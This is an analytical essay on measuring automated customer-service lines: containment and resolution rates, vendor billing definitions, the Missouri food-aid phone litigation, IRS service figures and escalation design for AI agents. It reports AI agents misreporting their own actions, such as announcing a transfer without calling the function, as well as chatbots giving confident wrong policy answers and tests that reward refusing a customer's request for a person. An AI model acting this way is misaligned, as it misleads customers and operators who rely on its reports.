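The US Postal Service set a target of containing 80% of calls. Its line received more than 72 million calls in fiscal 2018 and contained 62% of them. In the first eight months of fiscal 2021, it contained 78%. The USPS Office of Inspector General concluded in 2021 that the Postal Service was overstating its containment rate because it counted every call that did not go to a representative as contained, even if the caller hung up before reaching a resolution.

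The Postal Service logged whether callers stayed for the recorded thank-you message at the end, and in most contained calls the caller hung up before it. Some of these callers had heard their tracking status and needed nothing more, while others had lost patience with the menus, but the log did not separate the two. The Postal Service did track people who hung up in the queue for a representative and treated those calls as a problem, but it counted callers who gave up at the menu as successes.

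The rates varied widely by type of call:

| Type of call | Contained, October 2020 to May 2021 | Change since fiscal 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| General enquiries | 93% | Not given |
| Passports | 91% | Not given |
| Finding a post office | 90% | Not given |
| Package tracking | 72% | +24 points |
| International tracking | 63% | Not given |
| Redelivery | 62% | +19 points |
| Holding mail | 60% | +12 points |
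| Change of address | 56% | +12 points |
| Specialist topics | Often under 5% | Not given |

I am suspicious of the two highest rates. The system files every call as a general enquiry until the caller chooses something else, so anyone who hangs up during the greeting probably stays in that category. General enquiries were nearly half of all calls, and with a containment rate of 93% they made up more than half of all contained calls. Some of those callers will have left satisfied, perhaps after hearing a service alert about the pandemic. For passport calls, the automated system could only help callers find a post office that accepts applications. Either nearly everyone who called about passports wanted that, or many of them left without an answer.

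The inspector general's staff pointed out that the low rates at the bottom are a good sign, because those callers reached a specialist team that was more likely to help. Under an overall target of 80%, each of these transfers counts as a shortfall.

The improvement in package tracking looks more solid. The Postal Service had worked on those calls in fiscal 2019, and the share of surveyed callers who were very or mostly satisfied with the automated line rose from 44% that year to 57% the next. But overall containment also jumped 10 points between March and May 2020, when pandemic delays brought a surge of calls about late packages. A caller who hears that her package is still in transit may hang up having learned little.

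The savings estimate depends on the same count. The inspector general's figure of $5.91 for a staffed tracking call is based on an average of 7 minutes 27 seconds at about $0.79 a minute. In fiscal 2020 the line contained nearly 12 million tracking calls, which saved close to $69 million, and transferred about 10 million more, which cost nearly $58 million. The $69 million is correct only if every contained call replaced a staffed one. If 40% of those callers later rang back and reached a person, the saving would fall by about $28 million. The inspector general's staff acknowledged that the calls reaching representatives tend to be harder, so the contained calls might have been shorter and cheaper to answer. Even so, they wrote that it was "essential" for the Postal Service to maximize its containment rate.

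In fiscal 2020, 26% of customers who responded to the survey were very dissatisfied with the automated line, 20% found it very complex to use, and nearly four in ten had not resolved their issue.

Until the end of fiscal 2020, the Postal Service's satisfaction score gave a 75% weight to the survey of its automated line and 25% to the survey of callers who had spoken to a representative. From fiscal 2021 the Postal Service pooled the raw answers instead. People who reach a representative are more satisfied, and they filled in about 40% of the surveys, so the new formula alone would have raised the 2020 score from 60.03 to 61.90, above the 2021 target of 60.03.

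The USPS Office of Inspector General recommended that the Postal Service report separate rates for complete, contained calls and incomplete, abandoned calls. Management agreed, and promised new reports from its supplier in five phases ending by 31 December 2022. The office's page for its report lists the recommendation as open, which means the office has not confirmed the work, though the Postal Service may have built some of the new reports.

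### How wide the gap could be

Consider a line that takes 1,000 calls, transfers 220 and contains 780. Suppose 300 of the contained callers stay for the closing message and the other 480 hang up first. The 300 is invented, but it fits the finding that customers ended most of the contained calls. Assume that everyone who stays to the end got what she wanted:

- If none of the other 480 did, the machine succeeded on 300 calls, or 30%.
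- If all of them did, it succeeded on 780, or 78%.

The true success rate could be anywhere between 30% and 78%, and the containment rate does nothing to narrow the range.

Examining the 480 hang-ups narrows the range. The system's log can show where each caller hung up, and a caller who heard a tracking status is more likely to have been helped than one who left during the greeting. The operator can then listen to a random sample, which takes one person a few days. Say it checks 200 hang-ups on a line with this pattern and finds that 120 of the callers, or 60%, had heard what they asked for. The margin of error is about plus or minus 7 points, which puts the line's overall success rate between about 56% and 62%.

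A survey at the end of the call does not do the same job. The Postal Service offered its survey to callers who had completed an automated call flow, so someone who hung up at the main menu never heard it. In the example, such a survey could miss all 480 callers who left early. In fiscal 2020, about 694,000 callers completed the Postal Service's survey on a line that took over 90 million calls, or fewer than one survey per hundred calls.

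The survey misses callers who gave up, which makes it overstate success, and callers who hung up satisfied after hearing their answer, which makes it understate success. It is hard to know which effect is larger. But the survey does suggest that the assumption about the 300 was generous. If 40% of them had not resolved their issue either, only 180 were successes, and the range falls to between 18% and 66%. An operator can get a better answer by sending a short question the next day to a random sample of all callers, including those who hung up, though many will not reply.

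### Better measures and their gaps

The easiest improvement is the inspector general's proposal for separate rates for completed and abandoned calls, which exposes callers who hang up during the greeting or halfway through a menu. The rates depend heavily on when the operator counts a call as completed. Delivery of the requested information is a better marker than the thank-you message, because satisfied callers have no reason to wait for the message. An AI agent has no fixed sequence of steps, so the operator has to choose some other sign of completion, such as the agent having issued the refund the customer asked for.

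Tracking repeat calls catches failures that look like completed calls, but many phone lines lack the records to do it. *RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests how well AI models predict the effects of changes in a company, builds its simulated call centres from the call records of two banks. It defines a repeat as another call from the same person within 24 hours, but it could count repeats only for the half of calls with an identified caller. If 20% of the identified callers rang again, the rate for everyone could be from 10% to 60%, depending on how many of the others did.

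A 24-hour window also misses the customer who waits a week for a refund before realising that it isn't coming. But someone who calls daily to track a package may be perfectly happy. And a line can lower its repeat rate by being so unpleasant that customers don't call back.

Confirmed resolution means asking the customer whether her problem is solved. It catches silent failures because it doesn't count silence as a resolution. But most people don't answer, and those who do can only report what they believe. A customer who has just heard a wrong refund policy from a fluent AI agent may well say her question is settled.

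The fourth measure is the one Suhm favoured, the representative time that the machine saves. Peterson and Suhm (2005), in *Apparatus and method for quantifying an automation benefit*, a patent that Verizon owned, set out how to calculate it:

1. List the tasks that the automated part of a call can finish, such as taking an account number, reading out information or sending the caller to the right team.
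2. Time how long representatives take to do each one. In their example, taking an account number saves 15 seconds and reading out information saves 40.
3. Use the system's log to find the share of calls in which the machine finished each task.
4. Multiply the shares by the times and add them up, with a deduction for callers who went to the wrong team.

Peterson and Suhm analyzed 3,636 calls to one call centre. The machine fully handled only 2% of them, and in 18.7% the caller hung up without getting anything useful. But it captured the account number in 41.5% of calls. It saved an average of 13.4 seconds of a representative's time per call, after subtracting 2.8 seconds lost to misrouting. If all the hang-ups came before a transfer, the line's containment rate would have been about 21%, and in nine in ten of the contained calls the caller would have left with nothing. Peterson and Suhm's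 measure gives no credit for those calls, but gives 15 seconds of credit when a caller keys in her account number and then asks for a person.

In another of their examples, a redesigned touch-tone menu raised the saving from 17 to 26 seconds a call. With 15 million calls a year and representatives costing 52 cents a minute, the extra 9 seconds save more than $1 million a year.

The measure counts only the operator's time, so a menu that takes callers three extra minutes scores no worse. It also credits the machine for reading out information even if the information was wrong. Peterson and Suhm suggested regular checks to catch this. Representatives would note when a caller had reached the wrong team or the machine had taken down the wrong number, and the operator would question a few hundred callers the machine had handled alone.

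The measures would score the five parcel callers like this:

| What happened | Containment | Completed calls | Repeat contact | Customer confirms | Representative time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem solved | Success | Success | Success | Success, if she replies | Credit |
| Gave up at the menu | Success | Failure | Success, unless she calls again | No reply | None |
| Line dropped | Success | Failure | Failure, if she calls again | No reply | Only for finished tasks |
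| Believed a wrong answer | Success | Success | Success, until she finds out | Success | Credit |
| Switched channel | Success | Failure | Success, unless the operator links its channels | No reply | Only for finished tasks |

Every measure can count a wrong answer as a success, so the operator of an AI agent also has to check a sample of its answers against the company's records and policies.

### What vendors call a resolution

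Companies that sell AI agents usually advertise a resolution rate, but several of them count a customer's silence as a resolution. Intercom, which sells the AI agent Fin, counts a resolution as "confirmed" when the customer says something like "that helped" and "assumed" when the customer leaves after an answer without asking for more help. SparrowDesk, a smaller help-desk company, uses the same two terms. Gorgias, which serves online shops, applies a waiting period. Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents* describes a waiting period and a check by a language model.

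| Vendor and channel | What counts if the customer says nothing more | Waiting period |
|---|---|---|
| Intercom, chat and email | Fin gave an actual answer | None given, but the charge is cancelled if she returns to the same conversation |
| Intercom, phone | Fin gave at least one answer and the call ended "for any reason" | None |
| Zendesk, basic messaging | A language model judged the reply relevant | 72 hours of inactivity |
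| Zendesk, advanced messaging | A language model judged the request resolved | 2 hours from the first message by default |
| Gorgias | She needed no human | 72 hours |
| SparrowDesk | She left after the last reply | 24 hours |

Intercom's phone rule is close to the Postal Service's containment rate, but it also requires that the caller heard one answer. If the line drops after that answer, Intercom counts the call as resolved.

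Intercom says openly on its help page that when a frustrated customer leaves after an answer, it counts this as an assumed resolution and charges for it. The word "resolution" still misleads people. Stripe runs Intercom's billing, yet its article *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* describes the charge as applying only when a customer confirms that the answer worked.

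Some of the rules produce odd results. If a customer asks Intercom's Fin for a person, Fin can first ask her for some details, depending on the operator's settings. If she then stops replying, the conversation still counts as resolved. In one of Gorgias's own examples, a shopper reports that her refund hasn't arrived, reads an automatic message about how long refunds usually take, and clicks "yes, that was helpful". Gorgias counts this as a confirmed resolution, although she still doesn't have her refund.

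When an automatic reply suggests help articles, Zendesk records a resolution if the customer clicks on one and nobody posts a public reply within 72 hours. An unresolved ticket can therefore be counted as resolved because the company was slow to answer. One of Zendesk's customers, commenting on its *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions*, described a ticket that staff answered on a Monday morning, just after the 72 hours had run out. In that customer's test of about 100 tickets, about 30% of those counted as resolved weren't. This is one customer's count, but any company with a backlog could have the same problem.

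Zendesk also treats one person's visits over several channels as separate interactions, so a chat can count as "resolved" even if the customer then moves to the phone. The language model's check should catch chats in which the AI agent plainly failed to help. But Zendesk describes it as an evaluation of the conversation's text, so it may miss a wrong answer that sounds confident.

In May 2026 Zendesk began to separate "contained" resolutions, in which no human was involved, from "verified" ones, in which additional signals confirm that the outcome was complete and satisfactory. It charges only for verified resolutions, but it also changed its headline rate to include both kinds (*Announcing changes to AI agent reporting*, 2026). Suppose that, of 100 conversations, 35 are verified, 25 are contained, and the other 40 went to staff or involved no real request. The old formula gives an automated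 resolution rate of 35% and the new one gives 60%, with no change in what happened to customers. Zendesk says the old categories predated current AI agents and understated their work. The new dashboard shows the two kinds separately, so managers can still find the 35%.

### What paying per resolution rewards

These definitions matter more because vendors now charge by them. Intercom charges $0.99 per resolution in chat and email and $1.99 by phone. HubSpot moved its customer service agent to $0.50 per resolved conversation in April 2026. *HubSpot Joins the Outcome-Based Pricing Revolution* (Fisher, 2026) reports that Salesforce and AWS are moving towards pricing by results too. Gorgias currently charges a ticket fee and an automation fee when its AI agent resolves a ticket alone, but only the ticket fee when the agent hands the ticket over.

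The vendors have a reasonable case. Per-message pricing pays a vendor more when its AI agent talks longer, and OnTheFuze, a marketing agency that works with HubSpot's software, argues that older pricing models left the buyer with the financial risk of a weak answer. Zendesk similarly criticizes vendors that charge for deflections or whenever a conversation ends. Many satisfied customers also close the chat without a word, so a vendor paid only when customers confirm that their problem was solved would go unpaid for much of its good work.

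Here is an invented month of 1,000 conversations. The AI agent solves 400 problems, and 150 of those customers say so. Another 200 customers leave in silence without a solution, and 400 go to a representative. At $0.99 each:

| What the vendor charges for | Resolutions | Bill | Cost per problem solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed only | 150 | $148.50 | $0.37 |
| Confirmed and assumed | 600 | $594.00 | $1.49 |
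| Problems actually solved | 400 | $396.00 | $0.99 |

If the vendor charges for assumed resolutions, it already charges for the 200 unhelped customers and earns nothing extra by helping any of them. It earns another $49.50 if 50 fewer customers ask for a person, whether or not the AI agent solves their problems. Charging only for confirmed resolutions would remove that reward, but the vendor would then gain by having its AI agent repeatedly ask customers for confirmation.

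The buyer has a reason to check its bill, but with Gartner's median costs, it pays $0.99 for a customer who leaves unhelped and avoids a $13.50 contact with a representative. The vendor and the buyer both gain when the customer gives up, at least until she takes her business elsewhere. A vendor that exploited this would risk losing buyers who read their transcripts, so the incentive may have only a small effect.

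Some vendors have reduced the incentive to avoid handovers. Intercom doesn't charge when a customer asks for a person and gets one, or when its AI agent, Fin, detects frustration and hands over. It does charge $0.99, the same as for a resolution, when Fin completes a procedure that the operator designed to end with a representative. Intercom's *Understanding Fin Outcomes* justifies this by saying that a handover with context can be the right outcome. The principle is sound because it pays the vendor equally for planned handovers and resolutions. But it doesn't cover unplanned handovers, where Intercom earns $0.99 if a struggling customer leaves and nothing if she asks for a person. Zendesk (2026) now lets buyers see which tickets it counted as resolutions.

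That list makes a better contract possible. Each month the buyer could check a random 200 of the billed resolutions against its own records, including later contacts on other channels, and pay only for the share that turned out to be resolved. In the example, that share is about two-thirds, which would cut the bill from $594 to about $396, give or take $39. The vendor would then earn more by solving problems, because it would no longer be paid when customers gave up.

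## Harms that containment figures do not show

A contract that pays a vendor only for solved problems still treats every unsolved problem as equally bad, but the harm to the customer depends on why she called and what went wrong. She may never reach anyone, give up while waiting, miss a deadline, act on a wrong answer, or be harmed by a wrong action the system took on her account. The containment rate can count any of these callers as a success.

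### Missouri's food-aid line

Applicants for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the federal food aid once known as food stamps, must complete an interview within 30 days of applying. States normally have to schedule the interview, but Missouri has a federal waiver that lets its Department of Social Services send applicants a letter telling them to phone a call centre instead. An eligible person can therefore go without food aid because she couldn't get through.

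Two applicants and a charity sued the department in February 2022, and more applicants joined the case later. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri's *Holmes v. Knodell*, a ruling from May 2024, describes how the phone system handled interview calls in 2023:

1. The caller keyed in her case number or Social Security number and her date of birth. If her case needed an interview, the system sent her towards the interview queue.
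2. If the queue held fewer callers than a preset number, she joined it.
3. If the queue was full, the system estimated her wait and added two hours.
4. If the total ran past closing time, the system played a recorded message and ended the call.

The line closed at 6 p.m. When the queue was full and the estimated wait was two hours, the rule shut out everyone who called after 2 p.m. In the first half of 2023, the line routinely started turning callers away by that time. In July 2023 it ended 64,053 interview calls this way. Callers who got through that month waited more than 50 minutes on average, and callers abandoned 32% of the calls that entered the interview queue.

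The recorded message told callers to try again later. In early 2023 the department replaced it with a list of alternatives, such as web chat and local offices, and began to label these calls "redirected" instead of "deflected". Callers still could not complete an interview on the phone. One plaintiff, Denise Davis, tried the web chat twice, and both times it sent her back to the call centre.

The system also offered appointments, but only to callers who had already joined a queue, so those it turned away never heard the offer. The whole state had 15 phone appointments an hour, or at most 180 in a 12-hour day. In July the system was turning away about 3,200 interview calls per working day, though many were presumably repeat calls.

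Davis applied in December 2022 and then spent two weeks in hospital with acute kidney failure. After that she rang several times a week. More than once she joined a queue of over 700 people and held for two to three hours, until fewer than 100 were ahead of her. Then a recording told her the department had too many calls, and the system hung up. She missed her deadline of 30 January, and the department denied her application. Another plaintiff, Mary Holmes, who has throat cancer and lung disease, waited two hours behind 472 people and, the next day, an hour and 37 minutes behind 692. The department denied her application too. It did not dispute before the district court that both women were eligible, and both received benefits after going to court.

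Under the containment formula, all 64,053 of July's terminated calls on this line would count as contained, and Davis's many failed calls would raise the rate. The harm to her showed up in the separate computer system that records decisions on applications. Missed interviews accounted for more than half of denials in July 2023 and for almost 60,000 denials during the year. Some of those applicants had probably changed their minds or found work, so the figures do not show how many eligible people the phone line shut out. But the department could have investigated by matching its phone logs to its denials.

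Matters had not improved by March 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri's *Holmes v. Bax* (2025), an order in the same case:

| March 2025 | General line | Interview line |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 62 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Longest wait | 4 hours 46 minutes | 6 hours 4 minutes |
| Calls the system turned away | 15,990 | 50,488 |
| Callers who hung up in the queue | 12,799 | 15,896 |
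| Average wait before hanging up | 29 minutes | 37 minutes |

The callers who hung up had spent a total of about 16,000 hours on hold that month. Some callers are also more likely than others to hang up. In The Pitch's *‘Broken system’*, an applicant said that people with normal jobs cannot hold for four to six hours.

The judge ordered the department to get 90% of callers through within 20 minutes and to reject no more than 20% of applications for a missed interview. He also barred it from denying anyone who had made reasonable attempts to be interviewed, which included being turned away more than once or holding for over 15 minutes on two occasions. The rule on reasonable attempts is a good design for any phone line that people must reach by a deadline, because it uses the operator's own phone logs to protect those who could not get through.

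Whether Missouri has met the 20% target depends on whether missed interviews are counted as a share of applications or of denials. The order states that 48.22% of applications failed solely because of a missed interview, but the state's monthly reports measure the share of denials, so the true share of applications was probably lower. By September 2025 the share of denials had fallen to 37%, according to NCLEJ's *SNAP Advocates Defend Victories in Lawsuit Over Missouri SNAP Dysfunction* (2025), a press release from a legal charity that represents the plaintiffs. If Missouri denied half of all applications (an invented figure), 37% of denials would be 18.5% of applications, and the state would already have met the target even though more than a third of its denials still had nothing to do with whether the applicant qualified.

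In August 2026 a federal appeals court upheld part of the ruling. Judge Shepherd (2026), in *Holmes v. Bax*, wrote that the department had violated Holmes and Davis's constitutional right to due process. The state had argued that applicants could challenge a denial at a hearing afterwards, but the court held that this was not enough when the benefit pays for essential food. It also held that private individuals cannot sue under the parts of the food-aid statute that the plaintiffs relied on. It vacated the remedial order because the district court had not considered whether the plaintiffs had another legal remedy, and because the order covered every applicant in the state. The case went back to the district court, and the targets for waits and denials no longer bind the department.

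### The tax agency's level of service

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) reports a measure that sounds closer to what callers care about. Its "level of service" is meant to show how often taxpayers who ask for a person on the phone reach one. For the 2024 filing season, when most people file their returns, the agency reported a level of service of 88% and an average wait of 3 minutes.

Those figures cover 33 of the agency's 60 staffed lines, according to TIGTA's *Telephone Level of Service and Average Wait Times* (2025), an audit by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration. The other figures look much worse:

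| Lines and period | Level of service | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 33 main lines, 2024 filing season | 88% | 3 minutes |
| All 60 staffed lines, 2024 filing season | 63% | 8 minutes |
| 33 main lines, full fiscal year 2024 | 65% | Not given |
| All 60 staffed lines, June 2024 | 45% | Not given |

The main lines handled about two-thirds of the calls that staff answered. If that share held during the filing season, only about 40% of callers to the other 27 lines got through. Another 39 lines, which the agency uses for automated services and internal purposes, do not count towards level of service.

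The average wait can also understate how long a caller spends on hold. The IRS counts each transfer as a new wait, so a taxpayer who holds for 4 minutes, reaches the wrong person and holds for another 8 is recorded as two waits averaging 6 minutes, although she waited 12 in total. In fiscal 2024, staff transferred about a third of calls to a colleague at least once without resolving them. Some of those transfers were necessary, for instance when the caller needed an interpreter.

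The National Taxpayer Advocate, who represents taxpayers' interests inside the IRS, called the measure "materially misleading" and said it led the agency to put resources in the wrong places. TIGTA recommended publishing both figures for the whole year and for every staffed line. The IRS refused, saying that level of service does not show what taxpayers experience when they call and that waiting times for other lines would confuse the public. The first reason seems to support the critics, since officials had cited the figure to Congress as evidence of better service. The IRS is developing a measure of how often staff settle a problem at the first contact.

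Callers can also be cut off after they reach a person. TIGTA's *Limited Testing Shows Taxpayers Generally Received Courteous and Professional IRS Telephone Service* (2025) reviewed 831 recordings from April and May 2024 and found that 128 calls, or 15%, dropped or disconnected. Most of these ended while the taxpayer was on hold after speaking to a representative. The evaluators could not tell whether the caller, the representative or the equipment had ended the call, and the IRS does not track the reasons.

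The 15% is a poor estimate for the agency as a whole because a Spanish-language line for people who owe tax received about 6% of the calls on the five lines in the test but supplied 27% of the recordings. However, TIGTA's *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues* (2026) reported similar results from a statistical sample of 200 calls from early 2025, of which 22 had dropped, disconnected or never reached the promised transfer. In nine of the 22, the representative told the taxpayer that a transfer was coming and the call ended. A measure that stops at the first human voice would count these calls as successful.

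### Wrong answers and wrong actions

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a passenger could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. Another page on the same site gave the real policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets, flew and applied, but Air Canada refused the claim.

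In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, rejected Air Canada's argument that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. The tribunal found in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. It saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another.

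Moffatt's chat would have counted as a success at the time on almost any measure, because it needed no representative and Moffatt got a clear answer and acted on it. The mistake came to light only because the airline later had to decide whether to pay.

The Moffatt case is one dispute, and the chatbot answered before ChatGPT's release, so it cannot show how often current AI agents make such mistakes. *Chatbots in Consumer Finance*, a 2023 report by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, has a similar limit. The bureau estimated that 37% of Americans had used a bank's chatbot in 2022. It described customers who could not get a dispute recognised, received inaccurate information, or got stuck in loops of repetitive text with no way to reach a person. Its evidence on these problems came partly from complaints, which people make only if they know that something went wrong and where to complain.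 Complaints are therefore much better at revealing dead ends than wrong answers that customers believed.

Human staff give wrong answers too. In 14 of the 200 calls in the 2026 audit (7%, with a margin of roughly 4% to 12%), IRS representatives gave inaccurate information or mishandled the enquiry, for example by asking too few questions to understand it. An operator should compare an AI agent's error rate with a figure like this. But an AI agent that misreads a refund rule may give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks, while a representative's misreading affects the callers who reach that person.

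A system can also harm people without telling them anything false. Missouri's eligibility software automatically denied an application on day 30 if no interview was on record, without checking whether the applicant had tried to call. The department's automatic dialler rang most applicants only once. If an applicant answered and pressed 2 to say that she had no time for a 20 to 30 minute interview, it never rang her again.

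The district court compared Missouri with Michigan, which had used software to match food-aid applicants against a list of people with felony warrants. Michigan denied benefits to anyone who matched, with no further check, and some eligible people lost their aid. A federal appeals court upheld a ruling against Michigan.

Neither state's software held a conversation. An AI agent that can change accounts could misunderstand a sentence and cancel a policy or close a claim, and the call would still count as contained.

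### One containment rate, two very different losses

Suppose two banks each receive 10,000 contacts, of which 100 are fraud reports and the rest are about branch opening hours and other simple matters. Both have AI agents that contain 8,000 contacts and transfer 2,000. Line A sends every fraud report to a person but gives 80 callers the wrong opening hours. Line B gets the opening hours right but keeps 80 of the fraud reports and fails to block the cards. All the losses are invented:

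| | Line A | Line B |
|---|---|---|
| Containment rate | 80% | 80% |
| Contained callers whom the line failed | 80 | 80 |
| Resolution rate among contained callers | 99% | 99% |
| What each failure costs the customer | $15 for a wasted trip | $500 in stolen money |
| Total loss to customers | $1,200 | $40,000 |

Line B does 33 times as much harm. To do as much, Line A would have to send about 2,670 people to a closed branch, a third of everyone it contains. The result does not depend much on the exact figures. Even if each failed fraud report cost $100, Line B's customers would lose nearly seven times as much as Line A's. An accurate resolution rate would not distinguish the two lines either, because it gives every failure the same weight.

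The average of $500 may also hide much larger individual losses. If the thief uses only one card in ten but takes $5,000 each time, 72 of Line B's 80 customers lose nothing, and the other 8 lose enough that they could miss their rent.

To see the difference, an operator can estimate the loss topic by topic and add up the results:

expected loss = sum over topics of (contained contacts × share that failed × cost of a failure)

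The first number comes from the phone system and the second from checking a sample of conversations. The third is a judgement about what customers could lose, and even a rough figure is better than weighting every contact equally, as the containment rate does. The operator needs a separate sample for each topic where customers could lose a lot, because a random check of 200 contained contacts on Line B would include only about two fraud reports.

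### Who gets stuck

Speech recognition works less well for some callers than for others. *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 42 white and 73 Black Americans. The average word error rate was 19% for the white speakers and 35% for the Black speakers. Recognisers have improved a great deal since, and free-flowing interviews are harder to transcribe than answers to a menu, so these rates are poor estimates for a phone line today, but they do show that a good average can coexist with a large gap between groups.

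Retry rules can widen a gap in failure rates between groups. If, in a hypothetical case, 19% of one group's answers fail and 35% of another's, and each failure is independent of the last, the chance of failing three times in a row is about 0.7% for the first group and 4.3% for the second. The second group's failure rate is less than double the first's for a single answer, but about six times as high for three in a row. In practice one failure makes the next more likely, which would raise both figures.

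The effect on those callers depends on what the menu does after the third failure. If it transfers them, they have a frustrating minute and then reach a person, and the group's containment rate falls. If it ends the call, as in some of the sample code for phone menus, they are contained against their will and the group's containment rate rises. An operator that compares containment between groups could therefore completely misread the result. It would learn more by comparing what share of callers in each group got what they asked for. It can rarely group callers by accent, but it knows which language they chose and often their age.

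Non-native English speakers in Bohus and Rudnicky's room-booking study and older people in Delude's study also had more trouble than the other participants.

Andrew Dallas, a food aid recipient in Missouri, has epilepsy, with seizures about once a week and worsening "brain fog". In 2021 he wrote to the state department that handles food aid, saying that he could not understand things as other people do and asking for help. When his food aid came up for renewal in early 2023, he called the department's information line about ten times in three days. At least three times he could not get past the opening menu of language choices, and another time he heard that 234 callers were ahead of him. His benefits never lapsed, but an appeals court upheld the finding that the department had discriminated against him by failing to make a reasonable accommodation.

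Neither of the department's phone menus had an option to request disability help. Callers who needed it had to wait in the same queue as everyone else or find the civil rights office's number. Often they could not easily reach the department in other ways either. Holmes had no internet access or reliable transport, and another applicant was too ill to leave home. People who can easily go online or visit an office will do so when a phone line fails, so those who keep ringing are likely to include many who have no alternative.

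### What queues cost without automation

Phone lines staffed by people also fail callers, and on a larger scale than many chatbots. In the 2022 filing season, the IRS reported a level of service of 15% on its main lines, with an average wait of 28 minutes. The level of service rose to 87% a year later, after the agency hired about 5,000 more telephone staff. The IRS also added voicebots and moved other employees onto the phones during the busy months, so it is unclear how much each change contributed, but the hiring probably accounted for a large part of the improvement.

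Missouri's troubles also came mainly from having too few staff. Its call centres had between 200 and 300 people, who handled general enquiries, appointments, web chats and texts as well as interviews. The department estimated that answering 80% of interview calls within two minutes would take about 400 people working only on those calls.

Some of the harm came from too little automation. Holmes first called to request a paper application form. The phone menu had no option for that, nobody answered, and she paid a relative to drive her to an office. The district court's 2025 order required the department to add an automated option for requesting a form by post, without waiting on hold or entering a Social Security number first. This kind of request is well suited to automation because the caller only needs to give an address, and a mistake delays the form by a few days.

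Automating simple calls can also help people who need a human. Missouri's staff all have the same training and can do one another's work. If a machine took over 10,000 general calls a month at five minutes each (both figures are invented), it would free about 830 hours of staff time, enough for 2,000 interviews of 25 minutes. Applicants benefit only if the department keeps those staff on the phones, whereas HMRC cut staff after automating its lines.

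A fair test of an AI agent compares it with the service callers would otherwise get. In Missouri, nearly a third of the calls that reached the interview queue ended in a hang-up, and many more callers never got that far. A machine that failed one caller in five would leave fewer people without help, provided that those it failed could still join the queue and knew they needed to. But a caller given a confident wrong answer, unlike one who hangs up after an hour on hold, may not find out that she still needs an interview until the deadline has passed.

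## Escalation triggers in AI agents

Phone menus hand callers over to a human when they press 0 or make too many errors, for example. A customer who believes an AI agent's wrong answer does neither, so designers have to work out which triggers still work and what can replace the others.

### Where the handover rule sits

A language model only writes text, so other software has to carry out the transfer. An operator can put its handover rules in four places:

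- The prompt, which is the text that the model receives before the conversation starts, can contain an instruction such as "hand over every report of a death".
- A transfer function is a command in the operator's software. The model calls it by writing its name and a few details in a fixed format.
- A separate classifier reads the conversation alongside the model and flags certain customers, as the software that Wang and colleagues studied on Taobao did with frustrated ones.
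- Fixed rules in ordinary code count events or block actions, whatever the model writes.

Suppose the widow whose sentences the phone menu could not match contacts her late husband's phone company by chat. An AI agent that uses all four could deal with her like this:

| What the customer does | What acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Writes that her husband died last month and the company is still charging for his phone | Prompt instruction | The model recognises a bereavement, which the prompt reserves for staff, and asks for the account number first |
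| Gives the number and asks for last month's payment back | Fixed rule | The model drafts a promise of a $60 refund, but the code finds no approved refund on the account and blocks the reply |
| Complains that she has already explained all this | Classifier | A second program flags a frustrated customer and tells the model to stop asking questions |
| Waits | Transfer function | The model calls the function, which checks that a representative is on duty, puts her in the bereavement queue and sends the transcript |

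The model can also write that it is connecting her without ever calling the function, and the message is easily mistaken for the transfer itself. *τ²-Bench* (2025) simulates customer service conversations, with one language model playing the customer and another running the AI agent. Reviewers of its telecom conversations found eight errors by the simulated customer. In all eight, the customer accepted the offer of a transfer and ended the chat before the AI agent could call the function. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test for voice systems, the simulated caller has to stay on the line until the AI agent announces that the transfer is happening. A real caller would wait too, whether or not a transfer had begun. It is safer for the operator's software to make the announcement once the function has reported success.

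Some evidence supports moving rules out of the prompt. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared two designs over 703 simulated support conversations. One put the company's procedures in a single fixed prompt, and the other used software to control which procedure applied. The second followed the procedures much better, and with it OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini could outperform the larger GPT-4o. Both models are old, and the researchers work for Observe.AI, a contact centre software company, but the result fits the general pattern that code is more reliable than a long list of instructions.

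### Requests and repeated errors

The old triggers carry over to AI agents unevenly, and two new ones join them:

| Trigger | In a phone menu | In an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Request for a person | Pressing 0 or saying "operator" | A request in any words, at any point |
| Repeated errors | Unrecognised answers and silences | Repeated requests, clarifying questions, failed or repeated function calls |
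| Low confidence | The recogniser's score | A score that the operator has checked against outcomes, topic by topic |
| Listed topic | A menu choice, keyword or label | The same list, applied to free conversation |
| Promise or account action | Rarely needed, because the menu does only what its designers built | A limit in code |
| Wrong answer | Rarely needed, because designers wrote every message | A check on each reply before it goes out |

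A customer's request for a person is the escalation trigger that changes least from phone menus to AI agents. But a menu that accepts 0 transfers the call, while an AI agent can first try again to resolve the issue, and some tests reward it for doing so. *XYEval* (2026), which tests whether AI agents go along with bad advice from users, includes an airline customer who demands compensation for flights that, according to the company's records, landed successfully. The customer insists on a supervisor if the AI agent cannot pay, and the agent makes the transfer. *XYEval* treats this as surrender to an aggressive user. *MM-tau-p²* (Purwar and Choudhary, 2026), a set of tests from the customer service software company Sprinklr, similarly includes prompts meant to prevent "premature escalation".

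The argument for refusing a transfer is that a supervisor would have to apply the same policy, so the call would waste staff time. But the records may be wrong or leave out something the customer knows. An operator that trained its model to pass a test that rewards these refusals would be teaching it to turn away people who clearly asked for a human.

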